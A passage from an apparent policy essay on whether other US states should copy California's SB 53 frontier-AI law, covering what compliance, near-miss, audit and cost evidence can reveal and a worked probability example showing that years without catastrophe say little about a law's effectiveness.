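The copied law could still be useful in other ways. The state's attorney general could sue if California's did not, and local employees who reported dangers might gain protection. State officials would receive confidential documents, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that developers normally send to California every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The duties would also remain in force if California repealed its law. These are good reasons for a second or third state to act, but they matter much less for a tenth.

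Laws on hiring or lending are different. A job applicant in Kansas gains nothing from a right to human review that exists only in Colorado. If Kansas copied the law, it would protect more people and could produce evidence of how the law works in another state.

### What early evidence can show about rare disasters

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 and the laws based on it can ease this dilemma, because some evidence can arrive within a year or two:

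- **Compliance.** Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety framework. But the California Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, so a company could comply with a weak framework.
- **Near misses.** Failures that stop short of disaster are more common than disasters and can expose gaps in a law, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Their number is harder to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean more danger or better reporting. California will publish only anonymised totals, according to McGuireWoods (2025), so other states may not be able to tell whose safeguards failed.
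- **Audit findings.** From 2028, Illinois audits should show whether developers keep their own promises. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly lets state officials see the unredacted reports.
- **Costs.** Companies and regulators can count staff time, fees and delayed releases, though companies that want weaker rules have a reason to report high figures.

Legislators could use all of this to improve a law, but not to work out how many catastrophes it had prevented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year without an effective law and 0.5 percent with one. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 99 percent without an effective law and 99.5 percent with one, so such a year multiplies the odds that the law works by only 1.005. Ten such years multiply the odds by about 1.05. Doubling them would take about 138 years without a catastrophe, whereas one favourable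 signal doubled them in the cascade example.

Ten states with the same frontier law would not shorten that wait, because they would all be observing the same companies over the same years without a catastrophe. If legislators knew only that a catastrophe had happened, even that would only halve their estimate of the odds that the law works. They could learn much more by investigating whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework had covered the danger.
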